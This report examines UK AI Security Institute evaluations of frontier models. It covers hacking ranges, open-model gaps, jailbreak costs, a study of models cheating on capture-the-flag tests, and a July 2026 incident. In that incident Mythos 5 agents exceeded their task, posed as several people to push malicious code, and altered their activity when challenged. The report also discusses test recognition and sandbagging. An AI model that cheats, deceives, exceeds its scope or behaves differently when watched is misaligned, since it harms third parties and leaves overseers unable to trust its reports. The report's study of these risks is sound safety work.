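The report's estimate of the pace of progress was also soon out of date. The institute measures this pace by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured in hours of expert human work. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon for hacking was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to almost six times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and in May the institute could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

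The time horizons for hacking are rough estimates. The British institute had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were longer than eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so the test was too easy to measure its time horizon. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures, because the February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. METR, a non-profit research group, had already found a similar pace in software engineering, and the institute calculated that METR's results imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

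#### Biology and chemistry

The institute wrote private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry, and gave them to models and to people with PhDs or equivalent experience. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook them in both subjects during 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored roughly 61% in biology. Models also outscored experts on questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment, with the best scoring almost 90% higher.

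The institute also ran experiments with people, because good answers do not by themselves show that a model makes anyone more dangerous. In one, non-experts wrote a plan for a virology procedure, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high in the group with the model (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this odds ratio would mean that about 54% of the model group had, not the 94% you would get by multiplying 20% by 4.7.

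This result is better evidence about risk than the exam scores are, but a workable plan doesn't guarantee a successful experiment. The institute wrote that in its internal studies novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. The link between use and success is weak evidence that the model caused the success, because the most determined novices may have asked more questions. The novices' success with a model's help matters a great deal if it holds up, and the institute said it hoped to publish more of this work.

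Models could find the right DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to assemble them into a complete design. The institute used other models to grade many of the written answers and described checking these graders as an important part of its work on methods.

#### Autonomy and persuasion

Models improved equally fast on tests of working without supervision. In late 2023 the best models finished fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person more than an hour, and by mid-2025 they finished over 40%. Their success rate on simplified tests of the skills needed to copy themselves to other computers rose from 5% to 60% over the same two years. The institute had seen no evidence of a model attempting this spontaneously, and having the skills is only one of the conditions for losing control of a model.

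Persuasion is harder to test because it requires human participants and a computer cannot simply check whether the model succeeded. The institute ran large-scale experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive, and the journal *Science* published the study on 4 December 2025. Unlike the institute's blog posts on new models, the study had to pass journal review. Two weeks after publication, the institute wrote in its Trends Report that models had become more persuasive and that more people were using AI to research political issues. Even together, these separate findings do not show that chatbots have changed how people vote.

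Outsiders can check little of the Trends Report. The institute withheld the details of its most sensitive tasks to prevent misuse, which is easy to defend for biology. It also chose to show broad trends and wrote that it did not intend to compare particular models or developers, so the report is little help to someone choosing between two models or wondering which company is falling behind on safety.

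### How far behind are the open models?

In July 2026 the institute reported how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so the gap is roughly the time defenders have to prepare once a closed model gains a dangerous skill.

The institute compared each open model with the earlier closed model it most resembled, and counted the months between their releases. It used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and ten runs of the range The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched closed models from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the range, so the institute put the gap at four to seven months. In earlier unpublished tests, it had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

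The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than the other model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. On the range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in hacking at release, so by that measure DeepSeek was more than seven months behind. The institute treated the range results as the weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges, and because a model may stall on one after losing track of a long task, even if it has the hacking skill.

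The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6. A weaker model at a small fraction of the price may be the better choice for an attacker who can make many attempts.

The Trends Report had already cited outside estimates that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months overall. The institute added a measurement specifically for hacking, where a gap has more direct consequences than in school mathematics. GLM-5.2 lost its place as the strongest open-weight model at hacking within days, when the British and American testers published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

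Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, about the same as Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. That gap is consistent with the institute's estimate. But Kimi K3 finished the range in one of ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The average better measures a model's usual capability, but a patient attacker may care more about its best attempt.

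### American tests of Chinese models

The American center, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and concluded that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. The center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking. The center found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable than the American ones to *hijacking*, in which an outsider's hidden instructions take over a model working for someone else. It also found that they repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.

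Howard Lutnick, whose department houses the center, called reliance on DeepSeek "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The evaluation helped his argument, but its framing is open to criticism. It combined a real security weakness with market adoption, which has no bearing on whether a model is safe, and its test for Communist Party narratives could detect only one country's propaganda. These choices don't make the measurements wrong, and a company that lets a model read its email should care about hijacking regardless of the politics. But they made it hard for a reader to separate the technical findings from the case for buying American.

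The finding on cost did not hold for DeepSeek's next generation. On short hacking tasks that both models always solved, the British institute found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

CAISI, the American center, also evaluated that model and judged it the most capable Chinese model to date, about eight months behind the frontier. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, some of which appear below.

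| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek's model was close to the American ones in science and mathematics but far behind in hacking, so the single figure of eight months leaves out large differences between fields. The gap also varied between the two software tests. The model trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, which anyone can download, and by 34 on PortBench, which the center built and keeps private. This may be because public test questions were in the model's training data, or because PortBench is harder or tests skills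 that DeepSeek neglected. Keeping a test private keeps its questions out of training data, but it also means that nobody outside the center, including DeepSeek, can check the result.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 was more useful than the first DeepSeek evaluation. The two institutes published it on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot AI's target date for publishing the weights, so defenders learned what the model could do before anyone could download it. The testers also used a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that others can run. Its 41 tasks require a model to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of attack, which the strongest models reached on an average of 20 tasks.

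The American center has not published most of its 40 or more evaluations, and it has now ended its public reporting. Its public evaluations of Chinese models include American models mainly for comparison, and the American models usually do well in them. If the center found serious faults in American models in its unpublished tests, their developers and some officials may know, but customers do not. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the center examines American models as critically as Chinese ones.

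### A defended network falls

After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, the British institute said that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. It spent five months designing and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many of the practices experts recommend to real companies, and it has no deliberately planted attack path.

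The institute published the first results on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

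Small samples are less of a problem here. For 12 successes in 12 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 100%, so even at the lower bound the model would usually succeed. The 11 runs of GPT-6 Astra call for slightly more caution, because leaving out unfinished runs overstates a model's success rate if it was stuck when they stopped. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration. If it gave the models an easier way in, the network was less secure than its designers intended.

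OpenAI had switched off both models' cyber safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers could not expect the same help. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attack routes that its staff had not intended to leave open. This answers the most obvious objection to The Last Ones, which is that the route was there for the model to find. The test used a simulated network rather than a working company's, but the claim that such attacks only work on undefended systems is no longer good grounds for reassurance.

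OpenAI had partly anticipated the finding. Its safety policy defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OODA Loop reported that OpenAI first wrote that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, and later that the model had reached it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, had found that the model could discover unknown flaws in widely used software, but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Unlike Irregular's tests, the institute's result was independent evidence of the second ability in OpenAI's definition, although Irregular and the institute may not mean the same thing by a hardened target.

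The result for GPT-6 Astra appeared about three months after the model's release. For GPT-6.2 Astra, by Constantin's account, the institute ran its tests between 10 and 13 November, before the launch, and published about two weeks after the launch. Those dates also show that, after the White House dropped its request in October, British testers received at least one American model before its release.

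Two models already win every time on Zero Energy, so the institute can no longer use it to test whether a stronger model is more likely to win. It can still measure how quickly and cheaply models win. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to gain control of the network, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

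## How did safeguards and models' behavior hold up in the tests?

OpenAI switched off its models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test because the British institute wanted to measure what the models could do. In a safeguard test, the protections stay on and specialists look for a *jailbreak*, a way to get the model to answer a request it should refuse, such as one for help with a biological weapon. A capability evaluation produces a score, but the main result of a safeguard test is how much expert time the testers spent before they succeeded.

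Both kinds of test are about people who might misuse a model. Testers also study the model's own behavior, because it can do harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from its capabilities. Anthropic also admits that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

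### The rising cost of a jailbreak

The AI Security Institute first published safeguard results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It had tested five leading models and found their safeguards widely vulnerable.

By the end of 2025 the best defences were much stronger. For its Trends Report, AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the better protected one. The comparison covers only certain kinds of malicious request. Protection also varied between models, which matters because someone who wants help with a crime can choose the least protected model that is capable enough.

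By December 2025 the testers had found vulnerabilities in every system they had examined. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests, and reported that it worked against "the best defended systems". The hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak are a good measure of protection only while attackers need an expert. Once someone has automated the search, finding another jailbreak may take little more than computer time.

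Safeguards are still worth having. Most people with bad intentions are not experts and will probably give up well before ten hours, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps trying. Developers have also fixed some of the flaws that testers reported, so an attack that worked in a test may no longer work on the product. But a well-funded group with time and skill will probably get through eventually, and governments would be unwise to assume that safeguards will stop it.

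Open-weight models are harder to protect, because whoever downloads one can remove the filters around it. One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 the institute reported that this approach was effective and selective in open-weight models of proteins, but that its effects might not last if someone trains the model further.

### Cheating on cyber tests

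On 21 July 2026 the institute published a study of how often models cheat in its hacking tests. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges that limited what a model was allowed to do. The institute counted an action as cheating if it was a shortcut to the goal and either fell outside the task's scope or broke its explicit rules. The institute ran each of five models 475 times, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

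| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 11% to 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 10% to 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 9% to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 7% to 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 6% to 11% |

Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, but it could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat repeated runs of the same task as independent.

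The definition covers acts of very different seriousness. Some models searched the internet for a published solution, while others attacked machines that were not part of the task or probed the testing software for the answer. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) describes one case in which a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying and ran code that reached internet services outside the institute, which set off a security alert. The institute found no damage and tightened its security.

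When testers asked the models about what they had done, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time. Reading a model's written reasoning did not reveal every case of cheating either. The institute cautioned that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive, since a model may fail to classify its shortcut as forbidden. Either way, a user who cannot check the work cannot rely on the model's account of how it got the answer.

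The institute's staff had manually checked the runs behind its published capability results, so cheating should not have inflated the cyber range scores, but it may have inflated other testers' scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 records. With ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a public hacking benchmark, so estimates seem to depend heavily on the tasks and on how closely testers read the records.

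Dreadnode also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the instructions meant to stop them. Training may work better than instructions. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

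In June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI when someone asks. AISI based it on the ways real users raise the question, and it covers five languages in both text and speech. A system that answers a blunt question truthfully might still dodge a hint or a joke. In speech, a convincing voice can leave the listener with little to go on except the system's answer.

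Models in general are also becoming harder to monitor, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### The July 2026 incident

Four days after the AI Security Institute published the cheating study, models in one of its tests began acting against people who had no part in the test. The institute disclosed this on 4 August in its *Incident Report*.

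The test was a routine comparison of the institute's new cyber range with an existing one. The institute ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. The models worked on virtual machines sealed off from the institute's other systems. The institute deliberately gave them access to the open internet, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, the filters that block help with hacking, to see the most the models could do. Both choices were common practice among testers.

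The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by models against real people and organizations on the live internet, across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It posed as several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. It also contacted other people and tried to get them to run malicious code. The agent left accounts and messages online that agents in later runs found and used.

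Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five is a poor estimate of how often it would behave this way, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent, and some later agents built on what an earlier one had left behind.

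The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July and ended after the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Later that day they disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports.

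Some of the agents' actions had a limited effect in the real world, but the institute found no resulting harm. GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service and worked with the institute to remove what they had left behind and warn the users they had approached. The maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute acknowledged that in several cases the agents came close to succeeding and were stopped by people's vigilance.

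The institute was fairly frank about the causes. No one had told the agents to deceive anybody, and they seem to have done so because it looked like a way to finish the task. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Testers hadn't told the agents to avoid approaching real people because they assumed that models with safety training didn't need that instruction. No system monitored the runs as they happened. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough.

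The institute had some reason to revisit it sooner. The cheating study had already described a smaller version of the same problem, in which a model reached outside services when its task was impossible. In April the institute had also reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out which organization was running it and inferred a human operator's identity. Explicit prohibitions might have helped, but Dreadnode's results suggest they would not have been enough.

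### The pause and the three changes

After the incident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. On 1 October it announced that it had made the changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its testing. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls the changes the first phase of a longer effort.

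The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It introduced live monitoring that can flag or block an action that goes out of bounds. It also reassessed how it designs tests, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its remit. This includes checking that the intended route to a solution works, which addresses the faulty prompts.

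The pause lasted about eight weeks, while new models were arriving quickly. It may partly explain why the institute published GPT-6 Astra's results on the Zero Energy range three months after the model's release. In the last week of the pause, the White House was also reportedly asking American developers to hold back new models, so the institute faced limits on both its access to new models and its riskiest work.

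### Did the institute cause harm or uncover it?

The incident gives critics a good argument, because a government body set up to protect the public ran software that attacked members of the public and took three days to notice. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) introduced the news with "It happened again" and wrote that the institute had accidentally attacked other companies. Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* called the safeguards around agent testing lax. Muncaster's (2026) *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warning that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". Whitehouse was speaking of AI in general, but the institute had relied on this kind of detection.

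Defenders can answer that finding such behavior is the institute's job, and that it told the public within a week. The institute also published a 35-page technical report on its mistakes and planned an outside review by METR. Developers had also had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organizations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. OpenAI's testing partner Irregular found that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in the test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*.

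The institute compares well with Anthropic on detection. It caught its own incident while it was still going on, whereas Anthropic took until August to find one of its four cases, which dated from January 2026. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed that case. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The worst attempts by the institute's models failed, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models got into real systems. Anthropic also suspended its external hacking tests, but resumed them after about a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies*, while the institute took about twice as long to resume its own.

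The defence is weaker on two other points. Anthropic had published three of its cases on 30 July, before the institute disclosed anything, so openness is not unique to public bodies. Anthropic's models also got online through an error, while the institute connected its models on purpose, a considered judgment that turned out to be wrong.

The institute could largely have learned the same things safely, which weakens the case for taking the risk. Its researchers later reproduced the behavior in simulations that involved no real people. In September they used simulations to show that GPT-6 Astra carries out unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. But without the incident, they might not have thought to build these simulations. In December 2025 the UK government had reported that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior, and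 few people would have expected a government tester to find so much of it seven months later.

On balance, the institute deserves credit for its disclosure and criticism for its containment. It would deserve stronger criticism if something similar happened again, because it can no longer say it did not anticipate the danger.

### Models that recognise a test

After the incident, it was unclear whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. On 23 October the institute published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which put the model through simulated versions of the original test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers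 found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

This makes it hard to accept the excuse that the model thought it was only playing a game. If a model can give the right answer when asked and still attack, its belief that nothing is real may be more a justification for the attack than a cause of it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, particularly since in July the model reasoned this way about real people.

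Good behavior is harder to interpret because models can often tell a test from real use, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and misbehaves in 1% of those, but misbehaves in 10% of the tests it takes for real use. Testers would record misbehavior in 2.8% of runs. If the model always recognised real use, customers would see misbehavior in 10%. Running more tests would make the 2.8% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10%.

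A model could also deliberately do badly on a test to hide its abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI found in 2025 that models could sometimes do this when told to, but had seen no evidence of a model trying it unprompted. This finding was reassuring about the capability scores of the time, but is less so about newer models, which may be better at recognising tests and hiding what they do.

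The same problem affects the analyses of the July incident that the institute and Anthropic published on the same day. Both judged Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, and both found that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether improved training explains this or whether the newer models recognised that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Further simulations alone are unlikely to settle the question, since a model might recognise those too. Records of how the models behave in ordinary use would be better evidence, but no British law requires the companies that hold them to share them with the institute.

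## What tools, research grants and shared evidence did the institutes provide?

The British institute runs many of its tests on Inspect, software it wrote and released to the public in spring 2024. Other testers can keep using Inspect as new models arrive. The British institute has also paid for outside research and coordinated an international report on AI safety. The American institute has worked on guidance and standards.

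### How a test works in Inspect

Every test in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* has three main parts. The *dataset* is a table of questions, each with a correct answer or instructions for grading. The *solver* is the procedure that gets an answer from the model, and the *scorer* grades that answer.

The example tests whether a model can keep track of what different people believe. In one question, Noah leaves the patio while a sweater is in a bucket, and Hannah then moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for it, and the dataset's answer is "pantry". The test runs three solvers in sequence. The first prompts the model to reason step by step, the second collects its answer, and the third has the model criticise and improve that answer. Since the answer may be several sentences long, the scorer uses a model to judge whether it matches "pantry".

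All this takes fewer than 20 lines of code. To test another company's model, the user changes the model's name in the command and runs the same file, so every model gets the same questions, instructions and grading. Harder tests have the same structure. The solver can be an agent that types commands inside a *sandbox* (a sealed-off computing environment) or a person doing the same task for comparison. Testers can also set rules about which of an agent's actions need approval.

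### Who uses it

By about September 2025, 1,281 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred Inspect, which is little more than bookmarking it, and people had made 286 copies to modify, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect*. These counts are easy to collect but are the weakest evidence of adoption. Contributions are stronger evidence because they take more effort, and more than 240 people had contributed to the main program by June 2026. Outside groups have also built extensions, which the UK AI Security Institute lists. One, from the research group Transluce, helps testers search and summarise the records of what an agent did.

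Adoption of Inspect is more telling when an organisation gives up its own software for it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did so after a three-month trial, and told the UK AI Security Institute that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". METR built its testing platform on top of Inspect. Both examples come from the institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, which also mentions other governments without naming them. One of them is the United States. *CTF Archive* (2025), a paper about a collection of more than 650 hacking challenges, describes the American center using Inspect for its cyber evaluations.

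Beaumont (2025) called these the most widely used government-backed evaluation tools in the world in *Our 2025 year in review*. That is probably true, but few governments make such tools. Adoption by Apollo and METR is better evidence that they are useful, because both could have used something else. Without Inspect, Apollo would presumably have run similar tests on its old software, so groups like these mainly save engineering time and get results that are easier to compare. Small university teams probably gain more, because they could not have built anything similar.

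The ready-made tests are likely to become outdated sooner than the software, because many are public benchmarks whose questions may have ended up in models' training data. The institute launched Inspect Evals, a library of these tests, in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and Canada's Vector Institute, according to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*. The library began with dozens of tests and now has more than 200. The institute still maintains it, and released *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) on 23 November.

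JJ Allaire, who created Inspect while on the institute's staff, is now a founder at Meridian Labs, which developed several of its extensions. The institute therefore relies partly on outsiders for its tools. But Inspect is open source, so others could maintain it if the institute lost interest or funding.

On 18 June 2026 the institute added its Engineering Playbook, a guide to everything else a testing team needs, with links to the code where the institute has released it. The guide has five layers:

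- *Evaluate* is the testing framework itself.
- *Isolate* covers how to contain a model during a test, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- *Connect* handles requests to the companies' models, so that an organisation can audit them and control costs.
- *Run* is the researcher's working platform, with its data and computers.
- *Scale* covers running the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer.

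The institute hoped that organisations would use the guide to build their "own AISI". The July incident, which began five weeks later, came from an outdated judgment about containment rather than a failure of the isolation software, so a new testing team would need good judgment as much as the code.

### Three grant programs

The institute has run three public grant programs, with very different amounts of information about what became of the money.

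| Program | Sum promised | Sum awarded | Projects | Partners | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | £8.5 million, including £4 million for the first phase | At most £4 million | 20, from over 300 applications | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder | Announced May 2024; awards April 2025 |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | No figure announced | No list announced | None named | Opened March 2025; closed August 2025 |
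| Alignment Project | Over £15 million, later £27 million | Over £27 million | 60, from over 800 applications | Public bodies in the UK, Canada and Australia; companies; philanthropic funders | Launched July 2025; awards February 2026 |

The Systemic AI Safety Grants fund research on what happens when hospitals, courts, banks and other institutions depend on AI. Ministers promised £8.5 million for the grants at the Seoul summit, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. When applications opened that October, the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the first phase at £4 million, with the rest to follow in later phases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the 20 winning projects, including one on AI in high-hazard industries, led by the Health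 and Safety Executive's research centre with a partner firm, and one that develops AI risk training for union workers. Each project could receive up to £200,000, for a maximum of £4 million in total. The later phases seem not to have happened, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Blog* lists none up to late October 2026.

The Challenge Fund is the least transparent of the three. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported a budget of £5 million, and Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, gives a closing date of 1 August 2025. The blog announces no awards from the fund. The institute may have made unannounced awards, but outsiders cannot judge the fund unless they know what it paid for.

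The Alignment Project is much larger and funds *alignment* research, which is research on how to build AI that does what people intend and stays under their control. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. The project can also offer cloud computing and advice from the institute's researchers.

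Only part of the £27 million is British public money, and the institute has not published a breakdown. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. The institute is handing out money from companies whose models it tests. The money goes to researchers rather than to the institute, which limits the conflict of interest, but the institute has one more reason to stay on good terms with these companies if it wants them to fund another round.

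In February the UK AI Security Institute said that applications for another round would open in the summer of 2026, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely. The institute still expects to run other academic grants. Many alignment problems will take longer to solve than a single grant lasts, so a one-off round is worth less than its size suggests.

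### What the grants have produced

The first published results are useful, although none has solved a major problem. Four months after the Systemic AI Safety Grants were awarded, one funded project published *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well 25 models could work out where photographs had been taken. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came within a kilometer of the right place for 61% of pictures like those people post on social media, but within 100 kilometers for only 11.6% of random street views.

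The difference matters for privacy because the models did best on the kind of picture a stalker might use. About 85% of the social-media-style pictures contained text, which may have made them easier to locate. All the models are now old. The project's title also refers to ways to reduce the risk, but this paper only measures it.

The Alignment Project funded *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), in which Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested a method called alignment midtraining. This method trains a model on many documents about how it should behave, before it learns to act as an assistant. The hope is that good behavior will carry over to situations that no training example covers. The researchers invented a job in which the model chooses ships for trading runs. They first trained it on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who obey a charter of rules even when that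 costs more. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples changed to favor profit. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before. The institute found a similar gap between words and actions in Mythos 5. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies, and an invented shipping job is very different from real use. Still, the experiment gives good reason to doubt any claim that a model is safe because it can recite its principles.

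A third result, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), is purely theoretical. It applies a branch of economics that studies how to write rules that give people with private information a reason to reveal it. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an AI agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks. Suppose a company supervises capable models closely and leaves weak ones alone. A capable model that preferred to avoid supervision would then deliberately do badly on its tests. To prevent this, the company needs rules under which the model is at least as well off showing its ability as hiding it, but it needs no rule against weak models posing as strong ones. The paper works out which policies such rules can achieve when the company knows neither an agent's preferences nor its abilities.

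This could eventually help with sandbagging, but the paper is a preliminary draft with simplified examples. It also treats a model as an agent that has preferences and responds to incentives, and nobody knows how well that describes current systems.

Two other projects the institute highlighted in February don't yet appear to have published results credited to their grants. One is Scientist AI, from LawZero, the non-profit founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It aims to build a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. The system would learn from records of who claimed what, so a flat-Earth web page would teach it only that someone had claimed the Earth is flat. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) set out the theory in June, but it isn't clear whether the grant supported the paper. The other project, at Stanford, tests a training method whose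 outcome should be easier to predict.

### What would have been funded anyway?

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants to the Challenge Fund had to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Any applicant can claim this, and the institute has no easy way to check.

Several of the projects above were already under way in some form:

- Three members of the geolocation team had published a related study of the same kind of model in January 2025, before the grants were announced.
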